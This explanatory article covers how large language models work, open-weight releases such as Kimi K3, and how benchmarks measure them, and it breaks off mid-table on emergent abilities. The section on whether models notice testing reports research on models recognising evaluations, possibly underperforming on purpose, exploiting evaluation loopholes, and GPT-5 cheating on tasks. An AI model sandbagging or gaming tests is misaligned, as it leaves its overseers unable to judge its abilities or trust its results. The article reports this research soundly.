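# Large language models: what they can do, where they fail, and whether to release their weights

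## What is a pretrained language model, and what does releasing its weights mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser) run on such models. What a model can do depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Its developer sets these numbers through long and expensive training, then decides who gets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, meaning that they sell access but keep the weights on their own computers. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over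 whether to release weights since 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens before training. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has a list of about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's data sheet, *Kimi K3*. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token on its list, and the probabilities add up to 1.

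Given the words "She filled the kettle and made some", a model might assign a probability of 1/2 to "tea", 1/8 to "coffee" and almost 0 to "gravel", with the rest spread over all other tokens. To generate text, the program picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such predictions.

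In training, the model makes the same prediction on text that people have already written, so the correct next token is known. If the text continues with "tea", the training program adjusts the weights very slightly to make "tea" more probable in that context, then moves on to the next token. Because nobody has to label the text, developers can train on trillions of tokens. Grammar alone is enough to predict some tokens, but others require knowing a fact (the year after "The Battle of Hastings took place in") or working something out (the number after "17 × 24 =").

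The loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. "Tea" at 1/2 costs 0.69. Had the text said "coffee", at 1/8, the cost would have been 2.08, and a token at 1/1000 costs 6.9, so confident mistakes are expensive. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, and perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale:

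perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time. Its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The kettle model has the same average loss and perplexity if one text continues with "tea" and another with "coffee", since the average of 0.69 and 2.08 is also 1.39. A model that gave equal probability to every token on Kimi K3's list would have a perplexity of 160,000. The minimum is 1, which no model reaches on ordinary prose because people do not write predictably enough. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and both models split it into the same tokens.

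### Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning

All of this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model that has only been pretrained mostly just continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may write four more quiz questions instead of answering, because many web pages contain lists of such questions.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The developer first trains it on example conversations, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person or an automatic check (such as running code against its tests) scores the attempts. Training then makes the high-scoring kind of output more probable. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse some requests. It changes the same weights that pretraining set, so these behaviors are not stored separately in the finished file.

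The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though more computing power for pretraining still helps. The report calls these techniques "post-training", and includes letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which doesn't change the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, is an example of a model developed through further training. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers) as its predecessor, K3, but differs in having had more reinforcement learning on coding, 3D creation, financial research and long-running agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

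Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It uses much the same arithmetic as the original training, but anyone who has the weights can do it. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on notes written in its own style. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running the model, though some methods reduce this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers.

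### What the download contains

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines AI weights as the numbers a model has learned, which combine with its architecture to turn an input into an output. A weights file contains very large tables of numbers, with each table labeled by its place in the model. The architecture specifies which multiplications and additions to carry out, and in what order. The weights can't be used without it, so a release normally also includes a configuration file, the list of tokens and some code.

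Even then, somebody has to write software that can run the model efficiently. Kimi K3's architecture differs from the usual one, so the team behind vLLM, a free program for serving models, had to redesign part of the program's memory handling. K3 also requires conversations in an exact format, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the special code that converts ordinary messages into that format.

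*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of a possible release into three overlapping groups. The first is access to the model itself, including its weights. The second is material that helps outsiders analyse the model's risks, including the training and fine-tuning data, information about the people whose feedback shaped the model, and the results of the developer's own tests. The third is material that would let someone build the model again, including the training code, the settings and the record of how the loss fell. A developer can publish the weights and withhold most of the rest. The weights file also doesn't include whatever the provider runs around its hosted version, such as filters on requests and answers.

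### Levels of access

Solaiman also describes six levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one that is released in full. The examples for every level except the fifth are Solaiman's.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What the provider can still see, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only (DeepMind's Gopher) | Read what the developer chooses to publish; perhaps use a product that contains the model | Everything. Outsiders may not know that the model exists |
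| Staged (GPT-2 in 2019) | Use the versions that are out so far | The timing and content of the next stage, but not weights already published |
| Hosted (ChatGPT, Midjourney) | Type something in and get an answer | All use of the service. The provider can swap the model, change filters, block a user or shut down |
| API (the original GPT-3) | Send requests from one's own programs; sometimes fine-tune on the provider's computers | The same as for hosted access, plus limits on the rate of requests |
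| Downloadable (Kimi K3) | Run, copy, inspect and fine-tune the model, and switch off its filters | Nothing about copies already out. The developer can still withhold other parts, such as training data |
| Fully open (GPT-J, BLOOM) | All of that, and also study the training data and try to rebuild the model | Nothing |

An application programming interface (API) lets programs send requests to a model on its provider's computers. Outsiders can use an API to learn details that the provider hasn't announced. For example, the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running its own testing software on OpenAI's API.

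The levels are less distinct in practice. Staging describes how a release unfolds over time, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, is now available to download. Gating, where the provider chooses who gets access, can apply to a hosted service, an API or a download. Solaiman points out that it works least well for downloads, because an approved user can pass the files on. A model can also occupy several levels at once. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 through its own apps and API, and promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to publish the weights by 27 July. It did so, and kept the apps and API running.

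The big step in the table is from API to download, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes as the point where a developer's operational control ends. A developer that offers a model only through an API can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or turn the system off, but it can do none of these things to copies that other people have downloaded. Deleting its own download page does not affect those copies.

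### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the phrase generally covers the last two levels in the table. The Open Source Initiative set a stricter standard in 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can make changes, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

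To meet the data information requirement, the developer has to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get whatever is public or for sale. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private as long as the description covers it. On this point the definition requires less than Solaiman's fully open level, where the training data itself is available. But it requires much more than a weights file, and it states that "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code.

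The other half of the test is the licence, which sets out what a recipient may legally do. The MIT licence, a common choice for free software, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. The author gives no warranty. Weights released under an MIT licence can still fall short of open source if the developer discloses too little about the training data.

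Kimi K3's licence starts from nearly the same grant and then takes some of it back. Under the terms that Moonshot AI attached to the weights:

- A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose total revenue (affiliates included) exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.
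- Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

The first rule is new. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT text plus the display rule, and that the K3 licence is no longer called a modified MIT licence. The $20 million threshold counts a company's whole revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi, and the newsletter Interconnected called it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. A firm that has to ask first is not free to use the model for any purpose, so K3 would fail the Open Source Initiative's test however much Moonshot disclosed about its data. Moonshot does not claim that K3 is open source, and Willison credited it for consistently writing "open weight".

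A licence is also a different kind of control from those in the table. It gives Moonshot grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, but does not let Moonshot see who is running the model or stop them.

### Who can run a large model

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits each, a coarse format that saves space; 16 bits is a common alternative. The size follows from that:

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

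The actual download is somewhat bigger. Hyperstack, which rents out computing hardware, measured it at 1,560.94 gigabytes in 96 files. Part of the gap comes from the 4-bit format, because each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. This brings the average to 4.25 bits per number and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Layers kept in a more precise format would account for the rest. At 100 megabits per second, the download takes about a day and a half.

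Running the model is harder than storing it on disk, because to answer at a useful speed it needs its weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the calculation. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of it consists of 896 blocks ("experts"), of which only 16 are used for any given token. This reduces the calculation to about 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of the total, but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts. Google gives the same warning about a mixture-of-experts model in its Gemma family.

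A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to Spheron, another hardware rental firm. Eight of the older B200 chips have 1,536, about 25 gigabytes too few for K3. The vLLM team also concluded that K3 needs one full B300 server or at least sixteen B200s, and wrote that the model "can barely fit" on the B300 server. Each conversation in progress also takes up memory, which quickly fills the remaining space. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 older H100s the day after the release, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or roughly $46,000 for a month of continuous use.

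Kimi K3 is more than 200 times the size of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Google estimates that loading Gemma 4 12B takes 26.7 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 13.4 at 8 bits and 6.7 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, with room for a conversation, and the smallest Gemma 4 models run on phones.

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes a data-centre server or the money to rent one. Everyone else has to use it through a company that has the hardware. On the day of the release, Willison found seven such companies offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Their customers have the API level of access shown in the table, but the company that can log their requests or close their accounts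 may not be the one that trained the model.

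## How are a model's abilities measured?

Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a model can do. They need these tests because a model with low perplexity may still be unable to repair a program or answer a chemistry question. A model's score also depends on the tasks, instructions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that the tester chooses.

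### One evaluation from start to finish

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests and published the results in July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of the tests was SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark of 489 real problems from 12 software projects. For each problem, the model gets a project's code and a description of a requested change, and has to make that change.

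CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It used a version with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. To rule out mistakes in the setup, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the results.

A model produces only text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. In CAISI's scaffold, the model repeatedly reasons in writing, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens, weighted by type. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23%, and every input token, new or repeated, counts for an additional 2%. Repeats add up because the scaffold resends the history at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and receives 10 million, of which 300,000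 are new, uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 tokens of its budget.

Automatic tests then check the changed code. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. For a success rate p on n problems, the usual formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.753 × 0.247/489) ≈ 0.020

The true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the measured rate, between about 71% and 79%. This range reflects chance in which problems ended up in the benchmark. Adding new problems would reduce the effect of chance, but running the same 489 again would not.

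METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, first tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the score. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

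### Prompts, limits and elicitation

The wording of a test already mattered for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested the model using prompts with no solved examples, one, or several. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Giving several examples is called few-shot prompting. It does not change the model's weights, and the model picks up the pattern from the prompt and continues it. Examples were especially useful at the time because GPT-3 had been through pretraining but not post-training.

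Current models follow plain instructions, but the wording of the prompt can still affect a model's score. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes finding good prompts and tools, and allowing enough computing time. For closed models, it can also mean turning off filters. CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the providers' outer safeguards disabled so that blocked requests would not count as failures. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while strong elicitation can produce results that ordinary users may never get.

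A tight limit on answer length can easily make a model seem less capable than it is, because a plain accuracy score counts an unfinished answer as wrong. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 mathematics problems to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The Qwen models reached the limit before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts, and the DeepSeek models in 5 of 300. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five of those answers and got three right.

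In Yang and Hou's experiment, the ranking of DeepSeek and Qwen reversed depending on who marked the answers. DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 7.9 points under automatic marking, but came out 6.9 points ahead after three other AI models re-marked some of the rejected answers. However, the re-marking covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected answers and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so DeepSeek had far more chances to gain. The result is good evidence that marking can decide a close comparison, but it is a poor guide to which models are better at mathematics.

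### One attempt or ten

Models pick tokens partly at random, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. If it succeeds in 12% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. A developer could truthfully report either a 12% success rate per attempt or a 72% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

The relevant number depends on the use. Someone who can recognise a correct result automatically, such as a programmer with a good set of tests or an attacker trying to break into a computer, may need only one success in ten attempts. The success rate is 12% for someone who has to rely on the first answer.

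The 72% also depends on the attempts being independent, and an average over many tasks can hide that they aren't. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved about a third of tasks near the limit of its ability every time, another third never, and the remaining third sometimes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency in METR's data on 26 models. In that data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts had been independent at the rates predicted from task length. In the extreme case, a model with an average of 12% solves 12% of the tasks every time and the rest never, so ten attempts still give 12%. A ten-attempt score therefore has to be measured with ten actual attempts at each task.

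### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, and few models have taken all the same ones. CAISI combines results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the probability p of success depends only on the difference:

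p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), or equivalently p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

The odds of success are p/(1 − p). When ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 10/11 of the time, or 91%. The stronger model would solve 53% of tasks that the weaker one solves 10% of the time, and 99% of tasks that the weaker one solves 90% of the time.

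CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models to fit its overall scale. The method assumes that the same gap in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, whether the question is about chemistry or code. This assumption cannot be quite right if one developer trained its model mostly on code and another did not.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way but uses total scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, draws on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose formula is:

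expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses. The slope α differs between benchmarks. If a model's capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, a slope of 1 gives an expected score of 73% and a slope of 3 gives 95%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

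If an old model and a newer one were both tested on benchmark A, and the newer one and a third model were both tested on benchmark B, the third can be compared with the first even though they share no test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Many scores came from outside sources that had used different scaffolds, so differences in elicitation can appear in the index as differences in ability.

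The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those two. These two numbers are arbitrary, like those assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that, unlike an extra degree, which is always the same amount of heat, an extra unit of AI capability is not a fixed amount. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160.

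Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture all of a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Still, the index agreed well with METR's time horizons, which are built on quite different principles, and accounted for 85% of the variation in their logarithm.

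### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow person does not dominate. It then fits a curve for each model:

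ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to match the model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which works out as 2^(a/b). For an invented model with a = 7 and b = 1, that is 128 minutes. The same curve predicts a success rate of 73% on tasks half as long and 27% on tasks twice as long. A stricter requirement shortens the horizon considerably: this model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 49 minutes.

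The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people in METR's comparison are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of work for someone who already knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

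The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 of METR's tasks and found that it holds fairly well overall but fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's results, and their correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

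The newest models are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR enlarged the set, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of about 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Human times are also less reliable for long tasks because more of them are expert estimates.

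In May 2026 METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored by hand. Hand scoring is slow and depends on judgement, but an automatic check can't assess the quality of a research idea.

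### Saturated and mislabelled tests

METR's problem is common. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it can no longer separate them, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on 30 hard high-school mathematics problems, Opus 4.8 scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.8 is about the size of its standard error, so it is almost no evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

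Faulty questions add to the difficulty. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had groups of six models answer each question 20 times and flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Chance alone would flag up to about 5% of questions. The method flagged 4% to 8% of questions on the mathematics benchmark MATH, depending on the group of models, and 48% to 58% on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A flagged question may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, but it may also contain a trap that catches stronger models, so someone has to read it to find out. CAISI uses GPQA Diamond for its own tests, a smaller set of questions that two experts both had to answer correctly.

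Even a benchmark with no errors may not measure the ability it is named for, which psychologists call the problem of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, or rephrasing it, changed the score a great deal, though a person who understood the arithmetic would hardly notice the difference.

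Combining benchmarks helps with errors peculiar to one test. Standard statistical methods for doing this look for a few underlying abilities that explain many scores at once. But Kearns found that, on results from a public leaderboard of open models, the main "ability" these methods identified was largely a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns's alternative, which treats size as a separate influence on ability, more accurately predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis. This is a reason for caution about any single scale of general capability, since such a scale can predict scores well without identifying what the models are good at.

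### Contamination, and the case of GLM-5.2

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages that include a benchmark or discuss its solutions. It can also happen during fine-tuning, or deliberately, when a developer wants a higher score. Removing exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases and translations remain.

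Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it contained the test questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried three methods on six older models, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects. A web search found 13.8% of the sampled questions together with their answers. When GPT-4o reworded questions to refer to their subject indirectly, the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. When the researchers hid one of the wrong options, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time.

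The last result is the most suggestive of contamination, since someone who knows the subject still wouldn't know how a wrong option was phrased. The other results are weak evidence, because a question can be on the web without a model having trained on it, and rewording may have made some questions harder. One model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29%, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring program misread its answers. Reddy and Karmakar estimated that contamination added about 4 points to scores, but they calculated this from a formula with an assumed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it directly.

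Testers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the questions secret. CAISI wrote its own benchmark, PortBench, and has not published it. Each task gives the model a working command-line program and asks for the same program in another programming language. Hidden tests then check how much of it works. CAISI's results on this benchmark and on SWE-Bench Verified, in percent with standard errors, were:

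| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 11.8 points on the public test and by 19.0 on the unpublished one, PortBench. The 7.2-point difference between these gaps is too small to show that GLM-5.2 had seen the public test in training and lost that advantage on PortBench. The standard error is √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points for the first gap, √(4.5² + 4.0²) = 6.0 for the second, and √(2.5² + 6.0²) = 6.5 for the difference between them. Chance would produce a difference of at least 7.2 points more than a quarter of the time.

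Percentage points also exaggerate the change in the gap between the two models, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ. Converted to odds, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Verified is 6.75 and GLM-5.2's is 3.05, a ratio of 2.2. On PortBench the odds are 1.54 and 0.72, and the ratio is again 2.2. On the scale that CAISI uses to combine benchmarks, Opus 4.8 leads by roughly 135 points on both tests. The conversion is rough for PortBench, which scores the share of hidden tests passed rather than tasks solved, but it shows no widening of the gap that could be attributed to contamination.

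GPT-5.5 trails Opus 4.8 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but leads it by 17 on PortBench, a reversal far too large to be chance. If GLM-5.2's wider gap were a sign of contamination, this reversal would be stronger evidence of contamination in Opus 4.8. A simpler explanation is that repairing a fault in a large project and rewriting a whole program are different skills.

None of this rules out that GLM-5.2 trained on SWE-Bench Verified. The benchmark is public, so any of the three models may have trained on it, and if two of them gained equally, the gap between them would stay the same. A better test would compare the models' results on similar problems from before and after their training data ended. CAISI's figures do show that Opus 4.8 is ahead of GLM-5.2 on both kinds of work, by more than three standard errors each time, and that its lead does not depend on a test whose answers were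 available online.

### Do models notice that they are being tested?

Keeping a benchmark secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. It could then refuse dangerous requests that it would accept from a real user, or do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

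The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently, and a change in behaviour is harder to establish than recognition. When METR examined GPT-5 before its release, it used another AI system to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review did find many cases of cheating. Such a review can catch only what a model writes down. METR's confidence also rested partly on the developer's own word, because it relied on OpenAI's answers to questions meant to establish whether the test results could be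 misleading.

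## What can the best models do, and how far behind are the open ones?

As of December 2026, the best publicly available models have closed weights. They can finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and AI has begun to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind, but the figure depends on which abilities the tester measured and how they calculated the lag.

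### The frontier in December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI has fitted a straight line to the record scores since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches about 168 on the day Fable 5.2 came out, so the model was six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. Its score was right at the edge of the range in which Epoch expected, with 90% probability, the next record to fall. Progress may be speeding up, but one score isn't enough to tell.

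Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which makes them about ten times longer each year.

Models have improved even faster at mathematics. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88% on that tier. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September.

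FrontierMath problems have known answers, which models could have memorised from their training data. Open problems avoid this risk because they have no known solutions. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The LessWrong author djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

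GPT-2, from 2019, could write a few plausible paragraphs before the text became incoherent. A year later GPT-3, with several solved examples in its prompt, added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time and five-digit numbers about 9% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, both models have time horizons of less than ten seconds.

### Where the gains come from

Larger models and more pretraining text account for much of the progress since GPT-2. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, shows how much a developer can gain without either. It has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training. The card gives these scores, in percent:

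| Benchmark | Type of work | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long software projects | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |

Z.ai attributes the improvement to more computing power for training, more varied tasks and more environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises during reinforcement learning). GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, just over a quarter as many as Kimi K3, yet it scores about the same on DeepSWE (66.9 against 67.5) and higher on Humanity's Last Exam (62.5 against 59.8).

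Epoch's trend line supports the same conclusion. The record on its index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. Reinforcement learning is a large part of what makes reasoning models different. Pretraining still matters, though, because Moonshot got K3 to a similar level with a much bigger model.

A model can become more capable after its release, which matters to anyone deciding whether to publish weights. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3, and any company with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and a large stock of practice tasks could have tried to do the same.

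### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave reasons to doubt that abilities grow smoothly as models get larger. If they do, a developer can see a dangerous ability coming several models in advance. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic questions until the version with 13 billion parameters, which did far better. The paper collected dozens of similar cases.

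Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, then:

probability of a correct answer = q¹⁰

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
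|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

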